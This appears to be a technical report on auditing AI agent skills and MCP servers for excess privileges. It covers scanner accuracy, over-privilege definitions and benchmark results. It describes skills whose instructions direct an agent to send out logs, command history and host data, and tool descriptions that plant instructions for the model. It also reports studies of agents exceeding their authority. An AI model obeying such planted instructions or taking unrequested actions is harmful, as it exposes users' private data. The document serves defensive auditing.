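Pandey and colleagues applied a similar inventory to 3,947 skill listings on SkillsMP and 2,362 on ClawHub, which they scanned between July 28 and August 25, 2026. They sampled across bands of popularity, measured by stars on SkillsMP and downloads on ClawHub. They left out the most popular skills, which already receive scrutiny, and those that nobody used. The results are therefore not estimates for either registry as a whole. The listings came from 2,392 publishers, one of which contributed 266.

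Claude Haiku 4.5 (for 5,791 listings) or Claude Sonnet 4.6 (for the rest) read every file in each skill and listed the skill's capabilities. Four fixed checks looked for embedded passwords, installers that download and run code in one step, invisible characters, and program files that a reader cannot inspect. The researchers then had an agent run all but three of the skills in a sandbox, and for most of them a model from another company, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, assessed the recorded actions. They ran skills whether or not the first stage had found anything suspicious, whereas earlier studies had run only the suspicious ones.

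Half of the listings contained evidence of shell execution. Evidence of reading files appeared in 35%, writing files and sending data over the network in 31% each, and access to credentials in 13%. Seven in ten had at least one capability that the researchers class as elevated. Credential access and network transmission occurred together in 397 listings, as they do in "expense-report", and the researchers recommend reviewing this combination by hand.

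The study's main contribution is to score intent and exposure separately. The threat verdict depends on a score for malicious intent, with 0.50 as the threshold for "suspicious" and 0.70 for "malicious". Exposure depends on how far a skill's capabilities reach and on properties that amplify them, such as acting autonomously or keeping memory. The capabilities do not count towards the threat score. The two measures combine as follows:

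| Exposure | Verdict: malicious | Verdict: suspicious | Verdict: benign | All listings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 154 | 34 | 561 | 749 |
| High | 52 | 75 | 745 | 872 |
| Medium | 0 | 23 | 1,007 | 1,030 |
| Low | 0 | 0 | 3,658 | 3,658 |
| All levels | 206 | 132 | 5,971 | 6,309 |

Of the 1,621 listings with high or critical exposure, 1,306 were benign and 315 were flagged. An auditor who checked only for malicious skills would therefore pass four in five of the skills that could do the most damage if someone exploited them or the agent made a mistake. Popularity doesn't help auditors find these skills. The share of listings with notable exposure rose with popularity on both registries, from 35.5% to 42.6% on SkillsMP and from 62.4% to 69.6% on ClawHub.

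Some of the 1,306 could be malicious skills that the scanner missed. To test this, reviewers read 140 randomly chosen benign listings in full and found no missed threats, which puts the overall miss rate below about 2.1% with 95% confidence. The bound is weaker for listings with high or critical exposure, because a random sample of 140 would include only about 31 of them. Finding no threats among 31 is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 9%. Even at that rate, over a thousand benign listings would remain in the two highest bands.

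The table's results for flagged listings are less certain, because the researchers had not finished their human review of those listings and give no figure for how many verdicts were correct. About a third of the listings with any sign of a threat were offensive security tools, which are hard to classify for the reasons Liu and colleagues found.

Declarations were a poor substitute for reading the files. Of the 6,061 listings with a readable header, only 770 (12.7%) listed any tools in `allowed-tools`. Pandey and colleagues compared these lists with the inferred capabilities in the five classes that both could express. They left out credentials and environment variables because counting those would have made nearly every declaration look incomplete. Of the 770 declarations, 457 (59%) understated what the skill could do and 304 (39%) overstated it, including 157 that did both. Only 166 (22%)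 matched. Skill authors most often left out shell execution and network access, and most often listed file reading unnecessarily.

The field exists to approve tools in advance, so an author who leaves out the shell may want the host to ask the user first. For this reason, the 59% shouldn't be read as a rate of deception. Overstating is worse for security in this respect because it removes prompts for tools the skill doesn't need. Declarations also vary by registry, for reasons the study doesn't establish. On ClawHub, 17.7% of the listings with readable headers declared tools, and 88% of those declarations understated the skill's reach. On SkillsMP, the figures were 9.9% and 31%.

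The sandbox runs recorded far less activity than the files suggested was possible. The agent called a shell in 518 listings, about one in twelve, although half of all listings contained evidence of shell execution. It read environment variables in 518, read credentials in 344 and made outbound requests in 286. It wrote files in 2,571 listings, the most common recorded action. One session follows only a few of the paths through a skill, so these figures miss much of what the skills can do.

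The listings can also include activity that the skills did not cause. Most came from a single run, with no comparison run in which the agent worked without the skill. In the smaller group with comparison runs, shell use and environment reads appeared in every one, so those two records couldn't be used to separate the skill's behaviour from the agent's own.

Reading a skill's files and running the skill often revealed different problems. Of the 3,339 listings where a risk was found, both methods found one in 978, only reading did in 1,653, and only running did in 708. Reading reported unvetted third-party components in 703 listings, compared with one for running. Running more often showed a problem spreading beyond the component where it began.

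Several features of the study limit how far readers can rely on its exact percentages. A model assigned the capability labels in free text, and the researchers later merged 70 of them into eleven groups. When they rescanned 89 listings, the verdict stayed the same for 84%, and most of the changes were in listings already near a threshold. They have not released their prompts, scoring rules or scan reports, so nobody else can reproduce the results. Three of the five authors work for Metano Labs, which builds and operates the scanner, and no outside party has evaluated it.

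These problems could change the shares considerably. They are less likely to overturn the finding that high exposure is much more common than malicious intent, because the gap is so large. The declaration count is even more reliable, since checking whether a header lists tools doesn't require a model.

### Inventories for MCP servers

An inventory of an MCP server needs to cover both its code and the text it sends to the model. That text includes the descriptions of each tool and its arguments, and Shen and colleagues point out that the argument descriptions can hold arbitrary text. A description may contain an instruction to open a file with some other tool, in which case the file read won't appear in the server's own code. If the server runs remotely, the auditor may have only this text, and has to mark what happens to data sent to the server as unknown.

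*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, a tool that drafts such an inventory. It searches code and descriptions using a rulebook that links words and code patterns to capabilities and gives each capability a weight. In Python code, for instance, `subprocess.run` indicates command execution, and opening a file in write mode indicates file writing. The tool then adds up the weighted findings into a risk score out of 100 and suggests restrictions, such as giving the server access only to the folders it needs.

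The tool can also run the server in a container, an isolated environment on the same machine. It sends test inputs to the server's tools while a monitor in the operating system records the programs, files and network connections involved. This can reveal capabilities that don't match any pattern in the rulebook.

The researchers tested the search on MCPTox, a benchmark of misleading tool descriptions based on 45 real servers. The search detected capabilities in 367 of 491 samples (74.7%). They report a 100% detection rate for samples with an explicit indicator, but this is close to counting only the samples where the search had something to match. Although the benchmark consists of attacks, the tool rated 92.3% of the samples as low risk.

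A second test used nine servers that their developers had deliberately made vulnerable. Searching the files produced findings for both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript servers, because the tool cannot yet analyse JavaScript. Running the servers produced findings for all nine. A finding means only that the tool detected some capability, not that it identified the flaw. Five of the JavaScript servers received the same score, 60.7, although their flaws ranged from outdated packages to a misleading name. The score probably reflects what all five do in normal operation. The test included no harmless servers, so it can't show how often the tool would raise a false alarm.

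The risk score is therefore a poor basis for approval. Huang and colleagues suggest using the file search as an automatic gate that blocks new code when the risk level is critical. None of the nine vulnerable servers reached that level by either method, so all would have passed. The seven JavaScript servers would have passed with a score of zero, which a hurried reader could take to mean that they had no capabilities. After checking that the tool supports the server's programming language, an auditor can use its findings as a first draft of the inventory, then read the code and descriptions to add what the search missed.

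## Judging whether the access is needed for the task

Suppose one user asks the agent to "add up the March receipts and show me the totals", while another asks it to "submit my March expenses to accounting". The agent loads the "expense-report" skill for both, and the same script posts the totals to the accounting service and sends a log to the skill's author. Only the second user asked for the posting, and the first may have planned to check the figures before anyone else saw them. A fixed list of permissions can't suit both users, because allowing the posting lets the skill send data the first user never agreed to send, while forbidding it prevents anyone from using the skill to submit expenses.

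*OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared the tools that agents called with the smallest set each request needed. Limiting the tool list to exactly that set removed most of the excess calls, but adding unneeded tools to the list increased the number of unneeded calls roughly in proportion. The exact list depends on the request, so nobody can write it without knowing the task.

*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem task-conditioned over-privilege. One example is a real skill, "deep-work", which records a user's work sessions and draws a heatmap of them. When a user asks for a graph of the last seven days, the skill also tells the agent to send the report to a recipient on Telegram, and to collect host identifiers, network settings and command history for transmission. A user who asked the agent to share the report on Telegram would have authorised sending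 the report, but not the command history.

### Authorisation and necessity

The researchers' definition covers an action *a* that a skill causes when a user gives the prompt *p*. It applies only to a set *T* of privilege-relevant types of action, such as reading sensitive data, sending data out, running commands and changing stored settings. An action of this kind is over-privileged under a prompt if the prompt does not authorise it, or if removing it leaves the task fulfilled. In symbols, where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not":

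```
OverPriv(a, p) = type(a) ∈ T ∧ ( ¬Auth(a, p) ∨ Unnec(a, p) )
Unnec(a, p)    = CorePres(τ, τ′) ∧ GoalSat(τ, τ′)
```

`Auth` holds if the prompt authorizes the operation, the data it uses, the destination and the side effects. `Unnec` is a removal test that compares τ, the record of the original run, with τ′, the record of a run without the action. `CorePres` holds if the new run keeps the main steps and side effects that the prompt requires, and `GoalSat` holds if the result still meets the user's goal, even in different words. Checking side effects matters when, for example, a user asks the agent to submit expenses. If the agent didn't post them, it would still display correct totals, and a judge who looked only at the display might think they had been submitted.

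Applied to the two transmissions, the definition gives these results:

| Transmission | "Add up the March receipts and show me the totals" | "Submit my March expenses to accounting" |
|---|---|---|
| Totals and key to the accounting service | Over-privileged: not authorised, and the user gets the totals without it | Justified: authorised, and the task fails without it |
| Log to the skill's author | Over-privileged: not authorised and not needed | Over-privileged: not authorised and not needed |

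A different request could justify the log. If the script keeps crashing, the user might ask the agent to send the developer an error report. That request would authorise sending error messages, but not any receipts the log might contain.

The definition needs both conditions because each misses cases that the other catches. Deleting line 4 of `report.py`, which reads the accounting key, makes line 5 fail because `key` no longer exists, and the script stops before it prints anything. By the removal test alone, adding up receipts would seem to require the accounting key. But a request for totals doesn't authorise reading that key, so the action still counts as over-privileged. Conversely, if a user points the agent at a whole documents folder, the request authorises reading the folder, but the March totals don't depend on the tax returns in it.

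Neither a skill's instructions nor a record of its actions can replace these tests. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) points out that a record of a run shows what an agent accessed but not what it needed. It derives the needed access from the steps written in skills and uses the result to train agents that grant permissions. Relying on those steps would be circular in an audit of an untrusted skill, because whoever wrote "expense-report" could justify the log by adding a step that calls for it.

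### From a skill's files to a verdict

The SkillScope tool applies the definition automatically. It first builds a graph of everything the skill's files tell the agent or the computer to do. Each action becomes a node with a layer (instruction or code), an operation and an object, so sending the diagnostic log would be "code, send, log". Conditions such as "if the user agrees" get their own nodes. Edges show the order of steps, the flow of data, calls from an instruction to a script, and results returned by the script. Conventional program analysis handles the code, and a language model helps interpret the prose. Every node includes a reference to the text it came from.

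A language model then compares each action with the skill's stated purpose, which it takes from the skill's name, description and instructions. It drops actions that fit the purpose and keeps those that don't, along with any whose fit depends on the request. For "expense-report", it would probably drop the action that reads receipts and keep both transmissions. In a test on 200 skills, this step kept 281 of 289 over-privileged actions and also kept 129 acceptable ones. Since the skill's author writes the stated purpose, a very broad description could make an excessive action seem to fit. An auditor working by hand should therefore test every credential read and outside transmission, regardless of the description.

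For each remaining candidate, SkillScope follows the paths in the graph that lead to it and has a model write a user request for each path. If the task needs input, the tool creates a small file, a toy code repository or a mock web service. It then runs the skill twice in an isolated environment, once unchanged and once without the candidate. It removes an instruction by deleting the step. For code, it disables only the candidate behaviour, for instance by making a function return immediately, so that the rest of the program doesn't crash for an unrelated reason.

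A judge model uses the original run to decide whether the prompt authorised the action, and compares the two runs to decide whether the task could still be completed after the removal. The judge must cite evidence for each verdict, and an automatic check rejects incomplete or inconsistent answers. After five failed attempts, SkillScope marks the case as unresolved. It never judges an action that didn't occur in the original run.

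### How accurate the verdicts are

To test SkillScope, Wu, Wang and colleagues annotated 200 skills, 100 with over-privileged actions and 100 without. Two people examined each skill, and a third reviewed cases they couldn't settle. SkillScope flagged 95 of the over-privileged skills and 6 of the benign ones. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 94.53%.

SkillScope was somewhat less reliable at judging a particular action under a particular request, which is what most of an auditor's questions concern. The annotators had labelled 737 such pairs. SkillScope caught 472 of the 507 over-privileged ones, but also flagged 33 of the 230 acceptable ones, or about one in seven. Blocking every flagged action would therefore interrupt a fair amount of legitimate work, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends measuring such false denials as well as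 prevented attacks.

The researchers ran six existing scanners on the same skills:

| Tool | Over-privileged skills flagged (of 100) | Benign skills flagged (of 100) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillScope | 95 | 6 | 94.53% |
| MalSkills | 86 | 12 | 86.87% |
| Skill Scanner | 81 | 26 | 78.26% |
| Caterpillar | 62 | 41 | 61.08% |
| Skill-Sec-Scan | 45 | 37 | 49.45% |
| MASB | 19 | 28 | 25.85% |
| Nova-Proximity | 14 | 32 | 19.18% |

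The comparison favours SkillScope, because the labels follow its definition of over-privilege, while the other tools look for malicious or dangerous skills. MalSkills still found 86 of the over-privileged skills without considering any user request, so most of the over-privileged skills in this set apparently look suspicious whatever the task. Knowing the task probably helps more with deciding which action is excessive, and when. The scanners don't show this because they judge each skill as a whole.

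Running the skills made the tool much more accurate. When the researchers replaced the paired runs with a model that judged necessity from the files alone, F1 fell to 79.22%, with 25 false alarms. When they kept the runs but based the test requests on the skill's description instead of the graph, the tool found only 76 of the 100 over-privileged skills. An auditor who tests only the uses listed in the description should also expect to miss some unnecessary access.

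Wu, Wang and colleagues then applied SkillScope to 68,312 skills from ClawHub and SkillsMP. It found possible over-privilege in 8,328 skills and validated it in 6,590 (9.6%). The Palo Alto Networks study found a much larger share of skills, 80% or more, with a mismatch between declaration and files. The two studies used different collections, but I would expect a gap anyway, because a user may well ask for an action that the skill's author forgot to declare. Of the 6,590 skills, 5,541 had at least one excess privilege that came from the written instructions and 1,498 had at least one that came from code, with some having both. An auditor who reads only the scripts would miss most of these cases.

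The researchers also reviewed 300 of the flagged skills by hand and judged about 94% of the findings valid, after weighting. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier test, where SkillScope wrongly flagged 6 of 100 benign skills. At that rate, roughly 4,000 of the 6,590 flagged skills would be false alarms, compared with about 400 based on the manual review. The benign skills in the annotated set may have been unusually difficult, since the researchers chose skills with a variety of sensitive operations that many ordinary skills lack. But the reviewers may also have been lenient, because they worked from SkillScope's own evidence and explanations. The 9.6% should therefore be treated as a rough estimate. It could also be too low, since the review covered only flagged skills and could not identify any that SkillScope missed.

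### What the test tasks leave uncovered

SkillScope derives its test requests from the skill's files, so they cover uses that the skill's author wrote down. The requests triggered 249 of the 261 task paths the annotators had identified. That share is high, but it doesn't measure how many real requests the tests represent. The annotators also started from the files, and they labelled a skill benign if they found no excess access in the tasks they tried. The tool and the annotators could therefore miss the same unexpected use.

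SkillScope has a model write each request so that it triggers a chosen path, but real requests are often less explicit. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a study of coding agents that exceed their instructions, points out that users rarely list which actions are off-limits. It also notes that if the test prompt stated the authorised scope, the agent would only have to match the wording, whereas in real use it has to infer the limits. An auditor should include a few requests as brief as the ones colleagues type.

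The test inputs are also simple. SkillScope has difficulty with specialised files and services that require a login. For "expense-report", it could set up a mock accounting service, but a mock that accepts everything wouldn't show what happens when the real service rejects a total. The tool doesn't cover flaws hidden in a third-party library unless they show up in a run.

Chance can also make two runs differ. An agent may skip a step or word its answer differently for reasons unrelated to the removed action. Wu, Wang and colleagues list this instability as a limitation. Someone doing the test by hand should run both versions several times before concluding that an action is unnecessary.

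### Making an excessive action conditional

Deleting an action because one task didn't need it may break another task that does. When Wu, Wang and colleagues deleted the over-privileged actions in their annotated skills, only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks still worked. SkillScope instead removes a confirmed over-privileged action from the skill's default sequence and allows it only when a condition is met. It writes the condition by comparing the test requests that justified the action with those that did not. For a skill that sends reports to Telegram, the condition is that the user has explicitly asked to send this report to that destination.

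The tool states the condition in SKILL.md and leaves it to the agent's model to interpret, because users can ask for the same thing in many different ways. It also splits a script that mixes several jobs. Rewritten along these lines, the instructions in "expense-report" might read:

```
Run scripts/total.py on the folder the user names.
Then show the user the totals.
Only if the user asks to submit the expenses to
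accounting, run scripts/submit.py.
```

The new `total.py` would not contain the accounting key or either transmission. The split protects the user better than the added sentence because, even if the model misreads the request, running `total.py` can't post the totals unless the library does so itself. SkillScope would also put the log behind a condition. An auditor who sees no use for the log could instead delete it and check that the remaining tasks still work.

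In the test, these rewrites reduced triggered over-privileged instances from 472 to 54, or by 88.56%. All 249 legitimate tasks still succeeded, and 236 of them produced equivalent output. The rewrites also worked in commercial agents, where between 27 (in the coding agent Trae) and 38 (in Cursor) of the original skills' 279 over-privileged actions still occurred.

The remaining instances were in skills where the agent overlooked the new sentence among the surrounding text or the tool hadn't fully separated the code. A written condition is weak because the host doesn't enforce it. It is suited to an honest author's careless design, but not to a malicious skill.

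### Logs, backups and redundant checks

Removing a log almost never changes the result of a task, so nearly every log is unnecessary under the removal test. This seems right for the log in "expense-report". The log may help the author fix bugs, but the author's convenience doesn't count under either condition in the definition. The script could also save the log on the user's machine and let the user decide whether to send it.

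A company, however, may require a record of every submitted expense. If the auditor only marks this record-keeping as authorised, it still counts as over-privileged, because the definition includes actions that are authorised but unnecessary. The auditor has to make the record part of the task, and can do so by adding the company's rule to the request and counting a run as complete only if it creates the record.

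Backups raise a different problem, because they matter only when something goes wrong. If a skill copies a document before editing it, the edit will succeed without the copy. A fair test therefore needs at least one task in which the edit fails halfway and the user wants the original back. *Aletheia* (2026) applies the removal test to permissions requested by the rule files that guide coding agents, and checks the finished program with functional tests rather than a model's opinion. This gives a firmer verdict, but only about outcomes that the tests cover, so a backup will appear unnecessary if no test checks that the original can be recovered.

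Redundant safety checks can mislead even a careful auditor. Suppose a skill deletes old files, but first runs two separate commands to check that none is still in use. Removing either check changes nothing, because the other still catches the mistake. An auditor who tested them one at a time could classify both as unnecessary and delete both. SkillScope's definition has this weakness because it is based on removing one action and leaving the rest of the skill in place.

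*PRISM* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) deals with redundancy more directly. It defines how necessary a tool is as how much the chance of success falls when the tool is missing, given a particular set of other tools. The same tool can therefore be unnecessary in one set and essential in another. In one case, an agent had to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. It used the shell to search the logs in 31% of normal runs, but removing the shell had no measurable effect because the agent read a copy of the logs with another tool. A count of how often the agent used each tool would have marked the shell as necessary.

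Testing every combination of tools would take too many runs, so Luo and colleagues test a sample and train a model to predict the results for the rest. The predictions were 88.7% accurate when one or two tools were missing, and 81.4% accurate when only 20 to 40% of the tools remained. The researchers warn that their simulated environments return a narrower range of results than real ones, which could make a tool seem less necessary than it is. For a single skill, an auditor can more simply remove actions one at a time, then remove all those that seemed unnecessary at once and rerun the tasks, including those in which something goes wrong.

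When one tool can replace another, a task may also have no single minimal set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their services. On Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's cloud services, 29.8 to 33.3% of tasks had several minimal sets, each sufficient for the task but allowing different operations. The share for Google was 3.2%. Removal tests give no basis for choosing between such sets, so the paper recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the access.

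### Vague requests and who decides

A user who types "do my March expenses" might want the expenses totalled, written up in a report or submitted. Zhang and colleagues tested how vague wording affects tool use by writing requests in precise, moderate and vague versions that all required the same tools. They gave these to seven models with access to simulated private data such as bank or health records. The models called almost exactly the tools they needed when requests were precise, and about 2.7 times as many when requests were vague.

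People who reviewed 340 of the extra calls considered 93.3% of those made for precise requests unwanted, but only 63.9% of those made for vague requests. The researchers therefore distinguish between what the user's words literally cover, what this user would want, and what the organisation's rules permit. The request "Do my March expenses" doesn't mention the accounting service, but many employees would want the expenses submitted to it, and a company might allow that only after a manager approves. An auditor who calls an action authorised should record which of these standards they used.

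Sometimes a request has to be clarified before anyone can judge what access it needs. *Beyond OAuth* (2026), which presents a test of task-based permissions, found existing test tasks that referred to "necessary channels", and had to specify which channels before anyone could decide whether a message was authorised. In live use, the agent can ask the user. In *DelegationBench* (2026), another benchmark, agents exceeded their authority in 10.5 to 26.6% of runs, and did so less often if they asked first. But too many questions cause approval fatigue, which Pirch and colleagues warn leads users to grant more access than they should.

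Asking an agent to justify its own actions is a poor way to judge whether it needs the access. Zhang and colleagues found that unneeded tool calls exposed 9% more private data when models had to give a reason for each planned call, but 36% less when they instead had to remove calls that the request didn't justify.

SkillScope uses a language model to decide what is authorised, and the verdicts vary with the model used. On the same test cases, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 33 of the 230 acceptable pairs and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrongly flagged 70. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged only 23, but it missed 65 over-privileged pairs, nearly twice as many as GPT-5.1. A model's verdict is therefore useful for sorting cases, but a person who knows the work should settle those that involve money, credentials or other people's data.

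*ToolFence* (2026), a system that checks each tool call as it happens, can make that judgement less subjective. It records whether each value in a call came from the user's request, another tool's output or the model. Its judge gives strong weight to a value that appears word for word in the request, and accepts a value from a tool's output only if the request supports using it. In "expense-report", both network addresses came from the skill's author, so the auditor has to check whether the user's request supports using each one. "Submit my March expenses to accounting" supports sending the totals to the accounting service, if the address in the script belongs to the service the company uses, but it doesn't support sending a log to the author.

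## Interpreting automated scanner verdicts

Removing actions one at a time and rerunning the tasks is slow, and an organisation may have hundreds of components. A scanner can sort them much faster by inspecting each component's files without running them and returning a verdict such as "clean", "suspicious" or "malicious". But what a verdict means depends on which files the scanner inspected, what it searched for, and how strong a finding had to be to count.

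### What each type of scanner inspects

Known-malware matching compares a component's files with records of earlier malware. The ClawHub registry computes a SHA-256 hash of each skill, a fingerprint that changes if any part of the skill changes, and looks it up in VirusTotal's database (The Hacker News, *Malicious ClawHub Skills*, 2026). VirusTotal also collects results from about seventy antivirus engines and services that rate web addresses (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, *ClawHub Security Signals*, 2026). A clean result means that none of them recognised a file or address as malicious on the day of the scan. A skill written last week may have no record to match, even if it is malicious.

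Code rules search the files for risky patterns. On ClawHub, their most common findings are dangerous ways of running commands, reading credentials from the environment, and passwords or keys written into the files. A clean result means no rule matched at the severity the scanner reports. Rules match code regardless of its purpose. In "expense-report", a rule would probably match line 4 of `report.py`, which reads the accounting key, but it would match the same line in any honest accounting tool.

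In a language-model review, a model reads the instructions, and often the code, and judges whether they fit the component's purpose. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source tool from the Chinese technology company Tencent, does this. The tool first indexes the skill's folder and searches it for risky patterns, which are only hints about where to look. The model then opens files, decodes obscured content, and compares what the skill does with its declared purpose. It can also look up addresses and program files in Tencent's threat records. The tool's report gives a location and a reason for each finding. A clean result means that this model, with this prompt, did not find sufficient signs of harm in what it read.

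| Scanner type | What "clean" asserts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Known-malware matching | No engine or database recognised a file or address | Harmful instructions, excess access, new malware |
| Code rules | No listed pattern matched | Whether the access fits the purpose, and harm that no rule describes |
| Language-model review | A model judged the text and code acceptable | Files it did not read, and what happens when the component runs |

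A single label can combine several types of check. OpenClaw, the project behind ClawHub, says its VirusTotal check includes Code Insight, an AI review that summarises what a skill's code does. Based on Code Insight's verdict, ClawHub automatically approves benign skills, adds a warning to suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scan daily. An auditor who sees a clean VirusTotal label should open the full report to see whether the label came from the antivirus engines, the AI review or both.

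A clean label of any type does not mean that a component is well built. Tencent (2026) found that hard-coded credentials, abuse of sensitive permissions and command injection vulnerabilities were widespread even in non-malicious skills.

### Two comparisons on ClawHub

ClawHub publishes results from several scanners for the same skill, so their verdicts can be compared. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) examined a snapshot of the registry from June 22, 2026, in which 61,990 listings had a usable result from each of three scanners: VirusTotal, a code-rule scanner and a scanner based on a language model. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of these listings, but all three flagged only 446, so the scanners disagreed on 23,702, or 38%. The largest group of disagreements was the 15,874 listings that only the language-model scanner flagged.

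Most of these flags marked listings as suspicious, not as malware. Xiong and Zhang counted both "suspicious" and "malicious" verdicts as flags, and the language-model scanner labelled 22,862 listings suspicious and one malicious.

To find out which scanner was right, the researchers needed labels that did not come from a scanner. They selected listings whose latest version exactly matched a copy archived in March, so that reviewers would read the same files the scanners had checked. Only 276 listings qualified. Two people with software security experience independently labelled 180 of them without seeing the scanner results, then discussed their disagreements. They flagged 69 skills for raising a specific concern that warranted human review, a broader standard than malice, but did not flag a skill just because it had access to something sensitive.

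The researchers then weighted the sample to represent all 276 listings:

| Scanner | Share of its flags that reviewers agreed with | Share of problem skills it flagged | Share of acceptable skills it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 67.4% | 61.1% | 18.7% |
| Code rules | 74.8% | 21.7% | 4.6% |
| VirusTotal | 50.7% | 25.1% | 15.5% |

The reviewers would have flagged 24.2% of the listings that no scanner had flagged. The published rates imply that about 107 of the 276 listings should have been flagged, and that about 37 of these had no flag. Combining the scanners by reviewing every listing with at least one flag would therefore have caught about 65% of the problem skills, only slightly more than the 61% caught by the language-model scanner alone. These rates apply only to this small group of listings, which had not been updated for at least three months, and other reviewers might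 use a different threshold. They are still a better guide to scanner accuracy than those from the other ClawHub study, because people set the labels.

Koc and colleagues examined a slightly earlier snapshot, from May 31, with 67,453 skill versions. They compared VirusTotal, code rules and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which looks for risks in a skill's instructions and declared capabilities. Some of the researchers work for NVIDIA and the others for the OpenClaw Foundation. Together the scanners flagged 35,600 skills, of which 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner and 468 by all three. Cohen's kappa was at most 0.08 for any pair of scanners, so their agreement was barely better than chance.

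The study's main contribution is to show how the disagreement depends on what each scanner inspects. It groups the skills by the registry's final verdict, which a system called ClawScan assigns:

| ClawScan verdict | Skills | VirusTotal flagged | Code rules flagged | SkillSpector flagged | No scanner flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
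| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

SkillSpector flagged three quarters of the suspicious skills but few of the malicious ones, and VirusTotal did roughly the reverse. The researchers' explanation is that malware usually sits in bundled program files, which antivirus engines check, while excessive authority and poor disclosure show up in the instructions. This fits how the scanners work, but the labels can't confirm it independently because they come from ClawScan, a language-model system (GPT-5.5 in nearly all cases) that receives the three scanners' results as input. VirusTotal may match the malicious verdicts so well partly because ClawScan relied on its results. The low agreement between the scanners doesn't depend on ClawScan's labels, and Xiong and Zhang found similarly low agreement three weeks later.

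An auditor who wants to know whether a skill would harm its user has to read the reason for a scanner's verdict as well as the label. For example, one skill copies meeting notes to the user's computer using the user's existing login. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, but ClawScan rated it clean because the skill is open about what it does. Another skill, for browser automation, received a malicious verdict because it promotes getting past websites' bot detection, which may not harm the person who installs it.

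### Why benchmark scores differ so widely

Makers of scanners often report accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of labelled examples. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious SkillBench*, combined 13 public collections into a set of 7,505 malicious and 2,235 benign skills. They accepted a malicious label only if the original source claimed malice and gave evidence for it, so being vulnerable, suspicious or flagged by a scanner was not enough. A clean scan alone did not qualify a skill as benign. They removed duplicates and left out 34 skills that some sources labelled malicious and others benign.

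On a random test set of 1,501 malicious and 447 benign skills, Cisco's scanner caught 6.5% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 0.4% of the benign ones. SkillFortify caught 55.3% and wrongly flagged 42.1%. SkillSpector, with its language model switched off, caught 3.3% and wrongly flagged 0.2%.

AI-Infra-Guard's results on SkillTrustBench look very different. Tencent's security lab built this benchmark with the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. Yang and colleagues report F1 scores for the scanner with nine language models. The highest were 0.985 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.984 with GLM 5.1. With Opus, the scanner had a recall of 0.997 and a false-positive rate of 0.066.

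Differences between the skills probably explain only part of the gap, because the two benchmarks overlap heavily. SkillTrustBench supplied about a third of the malicious records that Wang and colleagues collected and nearly three quarters of the benign ones. But Wang and colleagues gave each scanner only the SKILL.md file and ran it without a language model, whereas AI-Infra-Guard uses one to examine the whole folder. In "expense-report", the key and both transmissions are in `report.py`, so no scanner could find them from SKILL.md alone. The low recall figures describe these restricted configurations and probably understate what the products can do with a complete folder. Cisco's scanner also ran with an older version of one library than it requires.

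The scoring differs too. CUHK-Zhuque's *SkillTrustBench Leaderboard* uses a subset of 556 cases, of which 285 are malicious, 105 suspicious and 166 normal. The published rates match counting both malicious and suspicious cases as positive, which makes 390 positives. A scanner that flagged everything would then have an F1 of 0.82. Wang and colleagues instead average the F1 scores for the malicious and benign classes, and such a scanner would score 0.435 by that measure on their random test. A scanner can also get a high F1 on the leaderboard despite many false alarms. With GPT-5.5, AI-Infra-Guard scored 0.957 while wrongly flagging 18.7% of the normal skills.

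AI-Infra-Guard's developers helped build the benchmark, and they regularly revise the scanner's prompts and rules in response to its mistakes. If those mistakes included cases like the ones in the benchmark, the scores would overstate how well the scanner handles unfamiliar skills.

Wang and colleagues found a large effect of this kind when they trained a simple classifier on the words in SKILL.md files. On the random test, it caught 96% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 9% of benign ones. On skills from collections that were not in its training data, it still caught 96% but wrongly flagged 62% of benign ones. It had apparently learned to recognise the style of familiar collections and treated unfamiliar benign skills as malicious. An organisation whose skills look different from those in the public registries could see a similar jump in false alarms, even from a scanner with an excellent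 published score.

### What a flag means when malicious skills are rare

Recall and the false-positive rate don't directly answer an auditor's question, which is how likely a flagged skill is to be malicious. That also depends on the base rate, the share of malicious skills among all those scanned. Suppose an organisation scans 1,000 skills, 50 of which are malicious. Cisco's scanner, at the rates from the random test, would catch 50 × 0.065, or about 3, and wrongly flag 950 × 0.004, or about 4. The table gives the same calculation for SkillFortify and for AI-Infra-Guard with Claude Opus 4.6, using unrounded numbers for the percentages:

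| Scanner | Malicious skills caught (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) | Flagged skills that are malicious | Cleared skills that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's scanner | 3 | 4 | 46% | 4.7% |
| SkillFortify | 28 | 400 | 6% | 3.9% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 50 | 63 | 44% | Under 0.1% |

Before any scan, 5% of the skills are malicious. A clean label from Cisco's scanner lowers the probability that a skill is malicious only to 4.7%, so in this configuration it provides almost no reassurance. The scanner flags few skills, but nearly half of those flags are correct. SkillFortify catches far more malicious skills, but a flag from it raises the probability only to about 6%, and someone has to review 428 flagged skills to find the 28 malicious ones.

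The effect of a flag or a clean label can be written in terms of odds, the ratio of malicious to benign skills:

```
odds after a flag  = odds before × recall / false-positive rate
odds after "clean" = odds before × (1 − recall) / (1 − false-positive rate)
```

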